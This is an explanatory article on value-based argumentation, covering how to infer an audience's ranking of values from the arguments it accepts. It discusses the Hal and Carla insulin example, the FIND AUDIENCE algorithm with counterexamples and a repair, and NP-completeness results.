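# Inferring an audience's value ordering from the arguments it accepts

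## How an audience's values decide which arguments it accepts

Value-based argumentation is a formal theory of disagreement, developed mainly by researchers in artificial intelligence and law. It models a debate as a set of arguments, some of which are objections to others, and labels each argument with the value it promotes, such as life, property, equality or enterprise. An audience is whoever judges the arguments, and the theory describes an audience by how it ranks those values. Given the ranking, one can compute which arguments the audience accepts. The reverse problem is to find which rankings would explain the arguments an audience accepts. A solution would let someone infer a court's priorities from its decisions, or a person's from the arguments they find convincing, without asking anyone to rank values in the abstract.

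### Arguments and attacks

The theory rests on an older account of argument that doesn't include values. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) set out to formalise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. He ignored what arguments are made of and kept only a set of arguments and a relation of attack between them. One argument attacks another when it is an objection to it, regardless of anyone's values.

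In Dung's terms, a set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another member and, for every argument that attacks the set, some member attacks that argument. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. It represents a complete point of view that someone could defend against every attack.

Dung's first example is a quarrel between people from two countries at war. The first says that the other's government is blocking negotiations because it does not recognise his. The second replies that his government does not recognise hers either. These two arguments attack each other, so neither speaker is ahead yet. Then the first adds that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal to recognise it. This third argument attacks the reply and is itself unattacked. The only preferred extension now contains both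 of the first speaker's arguments.

Often neither side's argument defeats the other's. In another of Dung's examples, one argument is that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other is that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. Each attacks the other, so there are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument, and the framework provides no basis for choosing between them.

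### Adding values and audiences

More evidence may break such a tie when the dispute is about a fact, but it may not when the dispute is about what to do. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon describes two people arguing about income tax. One wants to raise it to promote social equality, and the other objects that enterprise should be rewarded. Each can accept that the other's argument is sound and that the other's value is good, while still disagreeing about which value matters more.

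The idea that an audience's values decide which arguments it accepts goes back to the legal philosopher Chaïm Perelman, who wrote *The New Rhetoric* with Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca and held that an argument has to win over a particular audience. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* starts from a passage in which Perelman says that people oppose each other over a decision "not because they commit some error of logic or calculation" but because they differ over, among other things, the ends to consider and the meaning to give to values. Perelman had lawsuits in mind, where both sides may argue soundly and the judge must still prefer one of them.

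Bench-Capon's extension of Dung adds two ingredients, a set of values and a label on each argument. In the notation of Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, a value-based argumentation framework consists of

- X, a finite set of arguments;
- A, the attacks between them;
- V, a set of values;
- η, a function that gives each argument x the value η(x) it promotes.

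A value here is a social or personal good, not a numerical strength or probability. A value ordering ranks all the values in V from most to least important, without ties. The notation v ≻ w means that v ranks above w. An audience may hold a complete value ordering or only part of one.

An audience's ranking of values affects only which attacks succeed. If x attacks y, the attack succeeds unless the audience ranks y's value, η(y), above x's value, η(x). An attack therefore always succeeds when the two arguments have the same value or when the audience has not ranked their values against each other. If the audience has no preferences, every attack succeeds, as in Dung's original framework.

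The set of arguments an audience accepts is the preferred extension under Dung's definitions, with "attack" replaced by "successful attack" throughout.

An accepted set can contain both an argument and another argument that attacks it, provided the attack fails. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe this as accepting x "even though y". For example, someone can agree that lower taxes would help enterprise and still hold that taxes should stay up because equality is more important. This person cannot act on both arguments, and should act on the accepted arguments whose own attacks all succeed. Such pairs are useful for inferring an audience's value ordering, because an audience that accepts both an argument and its attacker has shown that it ranks the argument's value above the attacker's.

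That inference is useful beyond a single pair of arguments because preferences in this theory are between values. Somebody who dismisses one enterprise-based objection because equality matters more must dismiss every enterprise-based objection to an equality-based argument in the same debate. Bench-Capon and colleagues regard this demand for consistency as a main advantage over theories in which people prefer one argument to another.

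All of this takes the values and labels as given, so an inferred ranking can only be as good as those labels. In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat choosing the values as part of formulating the problem. They report that a list made for a particular dispute often suits it better than a general-purpose list, such as those psychologists have proposed.

### Why one ordering gives one accepted set

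Dung's frameworks can have several preferred extensions, and deciding whether a given argument belongs to at least one of them is NP-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. With a complete value ordering, there is only one preferred extension, and checking whether an argument belongs to it can be done efficiently, provided that no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments promoting the same value.

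To see why, take any cycle of attacks that involves two or more values and find the value in it that the audience ranks lowest. Somewhere along the cycle an argument with that value attacks an argument with a different value, which must rank higher. That attack fails, and the cycle is broken. The same happens to every other cycle, so the successful attacks contain no cycles at all. Computing the accepted set is then easy:

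1. Delete every attack that fails for this audience.
2. Accept every argument that has no remaining attacker.
3. Set those arguments aside, along with everything they attack.
4. Go back to step 2 with whatever is left, and stop when nothing is.

Step 2 always finds an argument to accept. If every remaining argument had an attacker, tracing attacks backwards would never end, which in a finite set requires a cycle. An argument without attackers must be accepted, and any argument it successfully attacks must be rejected, so only one accepted set is possible. The running time is linear in the number of arguments plus the number of attacks.

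Bench-Capon illustrates the effect with three arguments, using colours to stand for values. Argument a is red, and b and c are blue; a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. In Dung's framework none of them is acceptable, because each argument attacks the only argument that defends it. If the audience prefers red to blue (red ≻ blue), c's attack on a fails, so a is accepted, b is rejected, and c is accepted, which gives the set {a, c}. If the audience prefers blue to red (blue ≻ red), a's attack on b fails, so b is accepted, c is rejected, and a is accepted, which gives {a, b}.

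Argument a is in both of them. An argument is *objectively acceptable* if every value ordering leads to its acceptance, and *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does. (Some authors keep the second term for arguments that some orderings accept and others reject.) Bench-Capon's interest in objective acceptability was practical, since it identifies points on which people can agree while disagreeing about values. Because argument a is objectively acceptable, knowing that an audience accepts it doesn't help anyone infer how that audience ranks red and blue.

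Bench-Capon defends the condition on cycles by saying that an odd cycle within one value is a kind of paradox and an even one a dilemma, which people should settle before they build practical arguments on it. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) makes the condition part of the definition of a framework. But real dilemmas do occur. If two people are dying and there is only enough medicine for one, the argument for saving each attacks the argument for saving the other, and both promote life. No ranking of values can choose between them. A modeller can avoid this problem by treating each person's life as a separate value, which lets an audience rank one above the other. Adding values increases the number of possible orderings, however. Two values have 2, four have 24, and ten have 3,628,800.

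### Hal and Carla

The best-known example in this literature divides its values this way. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla, also a diabetic, keeps insulin in her house, which Hal has no permission to enter. May he break in and take it? Doing so could put Carla's life at risk, although she can replace the insulin if either of them has the money. Bench-Capon borrowed the case from the legal theorists Coleman and Christie, who disagreed about whether Hal must compensate Carla.

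Bench-Capon's first tellings used two values, life and property. The version by Bench-Capon and colleagues has four: Hal's life (LH), Carla's life (LC), Hal's wealth (WH) and Carla's wealth (WC). It has twelve arguments, some of them plain statements about who has money. The statements of fact carry a special value, truth, which every audience must rank first, so that nobody can wish a fact away. Four of the other arguments are enough to show the machinery at work:

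- A1: Hal should take the insulin, for the sake of his life (LH).
- A10: Hal should not take it, even if Carla has money, for the sake of her wealth (WC). A10 attacks A1.
- A3: Hal should compensate Carla, for the sake of her life (LC).
- A11: Hal should not compensate her, even if he has money, for the sake of his wealth (WH). A11 attacks A3.

Nothing attacks A10 or A11, so every audience accepts them. Audiences can differ only on A1 and A3. An audience accepts A1 exactly when it ranks LH above WC, because the attack from A10 fails only under that ranking. Likewise, it accepts A3 exactly when it ranks LC above WH.

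These two comparisons have no value in common, so the answer to one leaves the other open. Half of the 24 orderings put LH above WC, and half of those put LC above WH. The orderings therefore fall into four groups of six:

| What the ordering says | Accepted set | One of the six orderings |
|---|---|---|
| LH ≻ WC and LC ≻ WH | A1, A3, A10, A11 | LH ≻ LC ≻ WH ≻ WC |
| LH ≻ WC and WH ≻ LC | A1, A10, A11 | LH ≻ WH ≻ LC ≻ WC |
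| WC ≻ LH and LC ≻ WH | A3, A10, A11 | LC ≻ WC ≻ LH ≻ WH |
| WC ≻ LH and WH ≻ LC | A10, A11 | WC ≻ WH ≻ LH ≻ LC |

An audience in the first row thinks that Hal should take the insulin and pay for it. By accepting A10 and A11, it also grants that both acts have a real drawback. An audience in the second row would have Hal take the insulin and keep his money. An audience in the third row thinks Carla's wealth is reason enough to leave the insulin alone, but it still accepts the argument for compensation.

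The fourth row is implausible, and a mild assumption rules it out. Suppose that each person's life ranks above their own wealth, so that LH ≻ WH and LC ≻ WC. Adding the fourth row's two preferences gives the cycle LH ≻ WH ≻ LC ≻ WC ≻ LH. Only six of the 24 orderings satisfy the assumption, with four in the first row and one each in the second and third.

### Running the computation backwards

The reverse problem is to infer the value ordering in this table's left column from the arguments in its middle column. If an audience accepts A1, A10 and A11 and rejects A3, then it ranks Hal's life above Carla's wealth and Hal's wealth above Carla's life.

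Bench-Capon and colleagues had a philosophical reason for wanting to infer an audience's value ordering from the arguments it accepts. A model that takes a value ordering as input assumes that people come to a debate with one. The researchers doubted this, citing the philosopher John Searle, who argued that preferences are typically the product of practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do), so such reasoning cannot always presuppose them. Searle (2011), in *¿Por qué no hay ninguna lógica deductiva de la razón práctica?*, the Spanish translation of a chapter from his book *Rationality in Action*, gives the example of a traveller who wants to get to Paris, where flying is the best way. The traveller also does not want to spend the money, queue at the airport, eat airline food or fight a neighbour for elbow room. Afterwards one can say that the traveller preferred Paris with discomfort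 to comfort without Paris. Searle accepts this description but objects that it suggests the preference existed before the deliberation that produced it.

Searle, however, was writing about desires. Bench-Capon and colleagues inserted the words about ranking values when they quoted him, and a claim about desires does not automatically apply to values. A traveller who has never weighed Paris against an airport queue may still have settled views about life and property. The reviewer of *Rationality in Action* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also thought that Searle's target, the standard picture of rationality, was close to a straw man and that he got its account of preferences wrong.

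The inference works whether or not Searle's point extends to values. If it does, people start with leanings towards some arguments and against others, like the politician in Bench-Capon and colleagues' example who must keep tax rises out of the manifesto and core aims in it. Those leanings then commit them to a value ordering, perhaps without their noticing. If it does not, the same calculation recovers an ordering they already held.

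How hard it is to infer an audience's value preferences depends on what the observer knows. The easiest case is when the observer knows the whole accepted set, so every argument outside it counts as rejected. For this case, Bench-Capon and colleagues give an algorithm that finds suitable preferences, or shows that none exist, in time that grows with the square of the number of arguments.

More often, an observer knows only some of the verdicts. Someone who knows only that an audience accepts A1 is left with twelve possible orderings. Finding them is easy with four arguments but can be very hard in a large framework, because the observer also has to work out what the audience might think of all the other arguments. Even deciding whether any ordering would make an audience accept a given argument is NP-complete.

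Verdicts can also be wrong, because people are careless or inconsistent, or because someone recorded them badly. A report that an audience rejects A10 is visibly mistaken, because it fits none of the 24 orderings. A mistaken report about A1 is worse, because six orderings will fit the verdicts perfectly and the audience's real ordering will not be among them.

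## Finding a value ordering when the whole accepted set is known

When an observer knows the whole accepted set, the task is to find a value ordering that produces exactly that set. Bench-Capon and colleagues call this problem Set Acceptance. They allow the answer to be a partial ordering if every complete ordering compatible with it produces the accepted set. A complete ordering is compatible with a partial one if it keeps all of the partial ordering's preferences. A complete ordering also counts as an answer if it produces the set, because no other complete ordering is compatible with it. The problem therefore has a solution whenever at least one complete ordering produces the set.

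One method is to compute the accepted set for every ordering, but much faster methods exist. With k values there are k! orderings. Dunne points out in *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* that some natural examples have fifteen or more values, and 15! is about 1.3 trillion.

The first algorithm for the problem appeared in 2004, in Dunne and Bench-Capon's *Identifying Audience Preferences in Legal and Social Domains*, as an aid to people taking part in a dispute. It is meant for a participant who knows which arguments they want to end up with but is unsure how they rank the values. If some ordering they are willing to adopt already produces that set, they should say nothing more. If not, they should look for a new argument that would make such an ordering possible, preferably one they would be happy to accept themselves. A participant who skips this check may be left with a worse set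 if the opponents stop talking.

### Two kinds of constraint

The first kind of constraint comes from attacks between accepted arguments. If x attacks y and the audience accepts both, the attack must fail, so η(y) ≻ η(x). If x and y have the same value, the attack cannot fail, and no ordering explains the set.

In *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation Questions*, Dunne writes this constraint as a logical clause with three alternatives: the audience does not accept x, does not accept y, or ranks η(y) above η(x). When the accepted set is known to contain both x and y, the first two alternatives are false, so the audience must rank η(y) above η(x).

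The second kind of constraint comes from the excluded arguments, those outside the accepted set. With a complete ordering, the procedure for computing the accepted set discards an argument only when an accepted argument successfully attacks it. Every excluded argument z therefore needs at least one accepted attacker y whose value ranks at least as high as z's. An accepted attacker with the same value as z always qualifies. If no accepted argument attacks z, no ordering explains the set.

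Any complete ordering that meets both kinds of constraint produces the right accepted set, S. The first kind ensures that no member of S successfully attacks another, and the second ensures that some member of S successfully attacks each argument outside it. S can therefore defend itself, because any successful attacker must come from outside S and some member of S successfully attacks it in turn. No outside argument can be added to S without bringing in a successful attack. S is therefore a preferred extension, and a complete ordering has only one preferred extension.

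The second kind of constraint is harder to use because there can be more than one way to satisfy it. Suppose an audience rejects the equality-based argument for raising income tax, and the only accepted objection to it is based on enterprise. Then enterprise must rank above equality. If the audience also accepts an objection based on privacy, the observer can conclude only that at least one of enterprise and privacy ranks above equality.

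### The FIND AUDIENCE algorithm

Bench-Capon and colleagues named their algorithm FIND AUDIENCE. It collects preferences between values as it goes:

1. Start with no preferences.
2. For every attack by one accepted argument x on another accepted argument y, report failure if they have the same value. Otherwise record η(y) ≻ η(x).
3. Add every preference that follows from those recorded. For example, u ≻ v and v ≻ w give u ≻ w.
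4. Report failure if the preferences contradict each other.
5. Go through the excluded arguments. For each excluded argument z:
   - (a) If some accepted argument has the same value as z, look for an accepted argument y that attacks z, where the recorded preferences do not put η(z) above η(y). Report failure if there isn't one.
   - (b) If no accepted argument has the same value as z, choose any accepted argument y that attacks z and record η(y) ≻ η(z). Report failure if there isn't one.
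6. Again add every preference that follows.
7. Return the preferences.

Step 2 applies the first kind of constraint and step 5 applies the second. In step 5b, it doesn't matter which attacker the algorithm chooses. If no accepted argument promotes a value, neither kind of constraint requires that value to rank above another, so all such values can go at the bottom of the ordering without causing a contradiction.

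The example in Dunne and Bench-Capon's paper is a good one to run. It is a smaller version of the insulin case, with four arguments and two values:

- A: Hal should not take the insulin, because he may endanger Carla's life (life).
- B: Hal can take it, because otherwise he will die, and the threat to Carla is only potential (life).
- C: Hal cannot take it, because it is Carla's property (property).
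- D: Hal can replace it after the emergency (property).

B attacks A, C attacks B, and D attacks C. The paper adds that A attacks D and reports that an audience that prefers life accepts {B, C}, while one that prefers property accepts {B, D}.

If we give FIND AUDIENCE these attacks and the set {B, C}, step 2 records life ≻ property, because C attacks B. Step 5 then fails at D, because D's only attacker is A, which is not in the set. The attacks are therefore inconsistent with the reported set, but they become consistent if D's attacker is B instead of A. The algorithm then returns life ≻ property for {B, C} and property ≻ life for {B, D}, as intended in the paper. The reason the paper gives for the attack also suggests that A is a typo for B. It is that Hal would be right to save his life even if he could not replace the insulin, which is the point of B, not A.

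Bench-Capon and colleagues state as a theorem that FIND AUDIENCE solves Set Acceptance in time O(|X|²), where |X| is the number of arguments, but they don't derive the bound. Steps 2 and 5 stay within it, since there are at most |X|² attacks to check. But the standard method for steps 3 and 6 takes time proportional to k³, where k is the number of values, and this can exceed |X|² if nearly every argument has its own value. This rarely matters in practice, because most examples have far fewer values than arguments.

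### An error in step 5a

More seriously, the theorem is false. Step 5a checks that z has a suitable attacker but does not record the preference that the attack may need to succeed. Under a partial ordering, an attack succeeds if the audience has not ranked the two values, but a complete ordering must rank them and may do so in a way that makes the attack fail.

The counterexamples below are not from the literature. A web search found no published correction, but later papers that cite the algorithm may discuss the problem. Step 5a is the same in Dunne and Bench-Capon's 2004 version and in a 2005 technical report by Bench-Capon and colleagues.

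In the simplest case, the algorithm misses a preference. Suppose there are three arguments about public spending. E1 supports a higher income tax for the sake of equality. N opposes the tax for the sake of enterprise, so it attacks E1. E2 supports free schools for the sake of equality, and nothing attacks it. An audience accepts N and E2 and rejects E1.

This audience must rank enterprise above equality, or N's attack on E1 would fail. But FIND AUDIENCE returns no preferences. Step 2 records nothing because no accepted argument attacks another. E2 has the same value as E1, so the algorithm uses step 5a. It finds that N attacks E1 and that no recorded preference blocks the attack, so it moves on. Because the algorithm returns no preferences, the theorem implies that both orderings produce the accepted set {N, E2}, but an audience that ranks equality above enterprise also accepts E1.

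If E2 were not in the debate, step 5b would record the correct preference. The algorithm loses it because the audience accepts E2, an uncontroversial argument about schools. Realistic debates are likely to contain many such cases, since people often reject one argument based on a value while accepting another based on the same value.

With four arguments, the algorithm can return an answer when none exists:

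| Argument | Value | Attacker | In the accepted set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | a | none | yes |
| y | b | none | yes |
| z1 | a | y | no |
| z2 | b | x | no |

Step 2 again records nothing. Both excluded arguments share a value with an accepted one, so step 5a handles them. It finds that y attacks z1 and x attacks z2, with no recorded preference against either attack, so the algorithm returns an empty ordering.

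There are only two complete orderings to check. If a ≻ b, then y's attack on z1 fails and the audience accepts {x, y, z1}. If b ≻ a, then x's attack on z2 fails and the audience accepts {x, y, z2}. No complete ordering produces {x, y}, so the algorithm should have reported failure. Excluding z1 requires b to rank at least as high as a, and excluding z2 requires a to rank at least as high as b. Each requirement can be met on its own, but step 5a never checks whether a complete ordering can meet both.

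The empty ordering is still correct if the audience really has no preference between a and b. Every attack then succeeds, so y defeats z1, x defeats z2, and the audience accepts exactly {x, y}. More generally, whenever FIND AUDIENCE returns a partial ordering, S is a preferred extension for an audience whose only preferences are those in that ordering. S may not be the only one. If E1 also attacked N in the tax example, the empty ordering would have two preferred extensions, {N, E2} and {E1, E2}. But the theorem is about every complete ordering compatible with the returned one, and it is wrong for those.

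Whether this matters depends on what the observer believes about the audience. An audience might have no view on how a and b compare, or might regard them as equally important. Bench-Capon and colleagues describe a neutral observer of the insulin case who ranks the two people's lives equally and above their wealth. For such an audience, {x, y} is a sensible accepted set. But an observer who assumes that the audience ranks all the values should conclude from {x, y} that either a verdict or the model is wrong.

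The 2004 version doesn't have this second reading, because Dunne and Bench-Capon define an audience as a complete ordering. Their last step returns any complete ordering that agrees with the recorded preferences. Given the set {x, y}, it returns either a ≻ b or b ≻ a, and both are wrong. A debater who relied on it would stay silent, believing {x, y} was available.

When FIND AUDIENCE reports failure, it is correct because it has found a constraint that no ordering can meet, so only its positive answers need checking.

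If step 5a recorded a preference, as step 5b does, the algorithm could fail because of which attacker it picked. Suppose an audience accepts three arguments, with values a, b and c, that do not attack each other. It excludes two others. The first has value a, and the accepted arguments with values b and c attack it. The second has value b, and only the accepted argument with value a attacks it. If the algorithm picks b's attack on the first excluded argument, it records b ≻ a. Excluding the second requires a ≻ b, so the algorithm reports failure. If it picked c's attack instead, it would find c ≻ a ≻ b, which works. Trying every combination of attackers would avoid the mistake but could take exponential time.

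Another simple change would be to require a definite attack, which Bench-Capon and colleagues define later in the same article as one where both arguments have the same value or the recorded preferences already rank the attacker's value higher. Every positive answer would then be correct, but the algorithm would wrongly report failure in the tax example, where the recorded preferences do not yet rank enterprise above equality.

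### A repair: ranking the values from the top

A better approach is to build a complete ordering one value at a time, starting with the most important. At each stage, some values already have a place and the rest are waiting. A waiting value v can take the next place when it meets two conditions:

- Every value that the first kind of constraint requires to be above v already has a place.
- Every excluded argument with value v has an accepted attacker whose value is v itself or already has a place.

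The algorithm places any value that meets both conditions, then checks the remaining values again. It returns the ordering once every value has been placed. If some values remain unplaced and none meets both conditions, it reports failure.

An ordering built in this way is always correct because it meets two conditions that, as shown above, make S the accepted set. When one accepted argument attacks another, the first condition ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. The second ensures that each excluded argument has an accepted attacker whose value ranks at least as high as its own.

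A report of failure is also correct. Suppose the algorithm is stuck but some complete ordering does produce S. Let u be the value that this ordering ranks highest among the values not yet placed. Every value ranked above u has then been placed, including every value that the first kind of constraint requires to be above u. Because the ordering produces S, each excluded argument with value u has an accepted attacker whose value is either u or one ranked above u, which has already been placed. So u meets both conditions and the algorithm could have placed it, which contradicts the assumption that it was stuck.

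The proof holds whichever values the algorithm placed earlier, so the algorithm never has to backtrack. Placing a value can make the remaining values easier to place, but never harder. In the three-value example, c has no conditions to meet, so it goes first. Placing c allows a to go second, and b follows. In the four-argument example, a can only be placed after b, and b only after a, so the algorithm correctly reports failure at once.

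Each pass through the arguments and attacks places at least one value or ends the search. With k values there are at most k passes, so the total time is at most proportional to k(|X| + |A|), where |A| is the number of attacks. For fifteen values, the search takes at most fifteen passes, whereas trying every ordering could mean checking about 1.3 trillion of them.

The algorithm can avoid the factor of k by keeping a count, for each value, of the conditions it has yet to meet. When the algorithm places a value, it checks only the attacks involving accepted arguments with that value and reduces the relevant counts. A value is ready to be placed when its count reaches zero. The algorithm then handles each attack only a fixed number of times, so the running time is proportional to |X| + |A|. This is within the O(|X|²) that Bench-Capon and colleagues claimed, and it avoids the time spent on steps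 3 and 6.

The repaired algorithm can also return a partial ordering, as Set Acceptance allows. After finding a complete ordering, it keeps the preferences that the first kind of constraint requires. For each excluded argument without an accepted attacker of the same value, it picks one accepted attacker whose value ranks higher in that ordering and keeps that preference too. Every complete ordering that includes these preferences meets both kinds of constraint, so the theorem holds for this output. Other orderings may also fit if an excluded argument had more than one possible attacker.

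### Running it on the insulin case

In the earlier four-argument fragment of the insulin case, A10 (Carla's wealth, WC) attacks A1 (Hal's life, LH), and A11 (Hal's wealth, WH) attacks A3 (Carla's life, LC). Suppose the observed accepted set is {A1, A10, A11}, so the audience would let Hal take the insulin and keep his money.

| Value | Must wait for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LH | nothing | |
| WC | LH | A10 attacks A1, and the audience accepts both |
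| WH | nothing | |
| LC | WH | the audience rejects A3, and only A11 attacks it |

LH and WH are ready at the start. If the algorithm places LH first and then WH, both remaining values are ready, and placing LC before WC gives LH ≻ WH ≻ LC ≻ WC. Other choices lead to the other five orderings that fit this accepted set. In general, the algorithm can produce any ordering that fits by placing the values in that order. The partial ordering it returns here contains only the preferences LH ≻ WC and WH ≻ LC.

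FIND AUDIENCE gives the same answer, because each argument in the fragment has its own value and step 5a never comes into play. The arguments share values if we go back to Bench-Capon's earlier labels and replace the four values with two, life and wealth. Now accepting both A1 and A10 requires life to rank above wealth, while rejecting A3 because of A11 requires wealth to rank above life. Both algorithms report failure. (FIND AUDIENCE gets this one right because step 2 has already recorded life ≻ wealth when step 5a looks for a suitable attacker.)

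But the audience may be coherent and simply care more about Hal than about Carla, which the two-value model cannot express. A report of failure therefore means that the verdicts, attacks and value labels do not fit together, and an observer has to decide which to change.

The values that cannot be placed in the ordering can help with that decision. Suppose someone reports the accepted set as {A1, A3, A11}, with A10 missing. LH, LC and WH can all be placed, but WC cannot, because the excluded argument A10 has that value and no argument attacks A10. Either the verdict on A10 is wrong or an objection to it is missing. In a larger debate, several values may each depend on another being placed first, and the observer then has to look at the whole group.

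### When the set is not the whole accepted set

Failure means that no ordering has exactly the given set as its accepted set, though the arguments in it may still be acceptable. Bench-Capon and colleagues stress this point because it explains how Set Acceptance can be easy when the problem for a single argument is hard. In the insulin fragment, half of the orderings accept A1, but none accepts A1 alone, because every audience also accepts A10 and A11. The algorithm also reports failure for {A10}, although A10 is objectively acceptable.

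An observer who has only a partial list might instead ask whether some ordering makes the listed arguments admissible, meaning that they don't defeat one another and need no other arguments to defend them. Bench-Capon and colleagues suggest adapting FIND AUDIENCE by making step 5 consider only the excluded arguments that attack a member of the set. This version can wrongly report failure. Given {A1}, it fails because A10 attacks A1 and no member of the set attacks A10. But {A1} is admissible for any audience that ranks LH above WC, because A10's attack then fails and A1 needs no defender.

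Ranking from the top also solves this problem if the second condition is changed. An excluded argument z now matters only if it attacks a member of the set. In that case, z's value can be placed once either some member that attacks z has the same value as z or a value already placed, or every member that z attacks has a value already placed. For {A1}, the changed condition requires only that LH be placed before WC. The earlier proof still works because placing one value still cannot make the others harder to place.

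An ordering found in this way explains why the audience accepts the listed arguments, since the accepted set for a complete ordering contains every admissible set. If the search fails, the listed arguments may still be acceptable together with arguments that are not on the list. The observer would then have to work out which arguments to add, and this step makes the problem hard.

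## Finding a value ordering when only some verdicts are known

An observer who knows only some of an audience's verdicts has to work out others before an ordering can explain them. In *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider give an example about a city development project. Arguments a and b concern sustainability (S), c and d concern economics (E), and e and f concern traffic (T). The attacks are:

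- b attacks a;
- d attacks b;
- c attacks d;
- f attacks c;
- a attacks d and e.

Suppose the observer knows only that the audience accepts a. Argument b attacks a and has the same value, so the attack succeeds and the audience must reject b. Only d attacks b, so the audience must accept d and rank economics above sustainability. But c attacks d and has the same value, so the audience must also reject c. Only f attacks c, so the audience must rank traffic above economics. Nothing attacks f, so there are no further conditions, and the only ordering that fits is T ≻ E ≻ S.

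Here one verdict settles the whole ordering. In the insulin fragment, knowing that an audience accepts A1 leaves twelve orderings possible. The city example is also easy because there is only one way to continue at each step. In a larger debate, an objection may have several answers, and choosing one may rule out an argument needed to answer a different objection. If the verdicts on twenty arguments are unknown, the observer has about a million combinations of verdicts to consider, although each can be checked quickly.

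### Turning a logic problem into a debate

Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that deciding whether some value ordering would lead an audience to accept a given argument is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed ordering can be checked quickly by computing the set of arguments accepted under it. To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, they translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a debate.

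A 3-SAT problem is a formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Their illustration has three clauses:

(x or y or z) and (not x or y or not z) and (x or not y or z).

Each variable becomes a ring of four arguments with two values. For x, the arguments are px, qx, rx and sx, and each attacks the next, with sx attacking px. The value of px and rx is "x-true", and the value of qx and sx is "x-false". If an audience ranks x-true above x-false, the attacks by qx and sx fail, so the audience accepts px and rx and rejects the other two. With the opposite ranking, it accepts qx and sx instead. The ranking therefore sets x to true or false.

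Each clause also becomes an argument, and one further argument, Φ, stands for the whole formula. These four arguments share a single value, con. Every clause argument attacks Φ, and the attacks always succeed because the values are the same. An audience therefore accepts Φ only if it rejects all three clause arguments. The attackers of a clause argument correspond to the ways of making the clause true:

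| Clause | Attackers of its argument | Accepted attackers when x and y are true and z is false | Accepted attackers when all three are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| x or y or z | px, py, pz | px, py | none |
| not x or y or not z | qx, py, qz | py, qz | qx, qz |
| x or not y or z | px, qy, pz | px | qy |

If x and y are true and z is false, every clause argument has an accepted attacker. Ranking con last makes these attacks succeed, so the audience accepts Φ. If all three variables are false, the first clause argument has no accepted attacker, so the audience accepts it and rejects Φ.

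The translation also works in reverse. If Φ is accepted under some ordering, every clause argument must have an accepted attacker, so the three switches give an assignment that makes the formula true. The example needs 16 arguments and seven values. In general, a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 4n + m + 1 arguments and 2n + 1 values, so the debate grows only linearly with the formula. A fast method for finding such orderings would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

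Five of the eight assignments make this formula true. Each variable is true in some of these five and false in others, so learning that an audience accepts Φ does not reveal how any one variable is set.

Deciding whether an accepted argument reveals a particular preference is also hard. Bench-Capon and colleagues ask whether some ordering with v ≻ w accepts an argument while no ordering with w ≻ v does. They frame this as a question about disagreement between two audiences, but a positive answer also means that accepting the argument reveals v ≻ w. They prove the question complete for Dᵖ, the class of problems that combine an NP problem with the complement of one. Even checking whether an acceptance carries any information is hard, because it requires deciding whether every ordering accepts the argument, which is co-NP-complete. To show this, they add to the debate an argument whose value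 is con and whose only attacker is Φ. Every ordering accepts the new argument exactly when the formula has no solution.

### Restrictions that make the problem easier

These are worst-case results, and in practice the number of values matters a great deal. If each check takes ten microseconds, trying every ordering of ten values would take about 36 seconds, although Kim and colleagues call it impractical even at that size. Trying every ordering of fifteen values would take about five months.

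When there are too many values for that, the structure of the debate may help. Kim and colleagues disproved Dunne's conjectures that the problem would be easy if no more than two arguments shared a value, or if there were only a few attacks between arguments with the same value. The table combines their results with Dunne's earlier ones. "Hard" means that the problem remains NP-complete.

| Restriction on the framework | Deciding whether some ordering accepts an argument |
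|---|---|
| One argument per value | Easy: rank the argument's value first |
| At most two arguments per value | Hard, even with only one attack between arguments of the same value |
| At most two arguments per value, and no cycles of attacks | Hard |
| At most two arguments per value, and two groups of arguments with no attacks inside either group | Polynomial time |
| At most three arguments per value, and attacks that form a tree | Hard |
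| Two groups of values, with no attacks between different values in the same group | Hard |
| Extended graph with bounded treewidth | Linear time |
| Bounded number of arguments per value, and a value graph with bounded treewidth | Linear time |

The polynomial-time method searches for chains like the one from a to f in the city example. The linear-time results use treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Many hard graph problems can be solved quickly when treewidth is small.

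Finding a value ordering can be hard even when the debate's attacks form a tree, because a preference between two values affects every attack between arguments with those values, however far apart they are in the tree. Kim and colleagues' extended graph accounts for this by linking two arguments if one attacks the other or if they have the same value. Their value graph instead has one node per value and links two values when an argument with one attacks an argument with the other.

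Bounded treewidth is a demanding condition on the extended graph. If n arguments promote the same value, they are all linked to one another, so the treewidth is at least n − 1. The method is therefore unsuitable for a debate in which dozens of arguments promote the same value. If such a debate has only a few values, trying every ordering works instead. The difficult debates have many values and many arguments for at least some of them.

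Kim and colleagues obtained the linear-time results from Courcelle's theorem, a general result about graphs of bounded treewidth. They note that an algorithm derived this way could be improved considerably, so the results do not yet provide a practical program.

### Building a position

Another approach starts from the arguments that matter to someone and adds others only as needed. Doutre, Bench-Capon and Dunne (2005), in *Explaining preferences with argument positions*, sort arguments into three groups: desired, optional and rejected. Someone preparing for a debate would put the arguments they want to keep in the desired group. An observer could use that group for arguments the audience is known to accept.

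A position contains every desired argument, perhaps some optional ones, and no rejected ones. There must be at least one audience for which

- no member of the position successfully attacks another;
- some member successfully attacks every outside argument that successfully attacks the position;
- every optional member helps to defend a desired one.

The last condition excludes unnecessary arguments. An audience may accept many arguments that aren't in the position.

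Bench-Capon and colleagues build positions through a dialogue between an opponent and a proponent. The opponent first points out attacks between desired arguments, and the proponent answers by ranking the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, as FIND AUDIENCE does.

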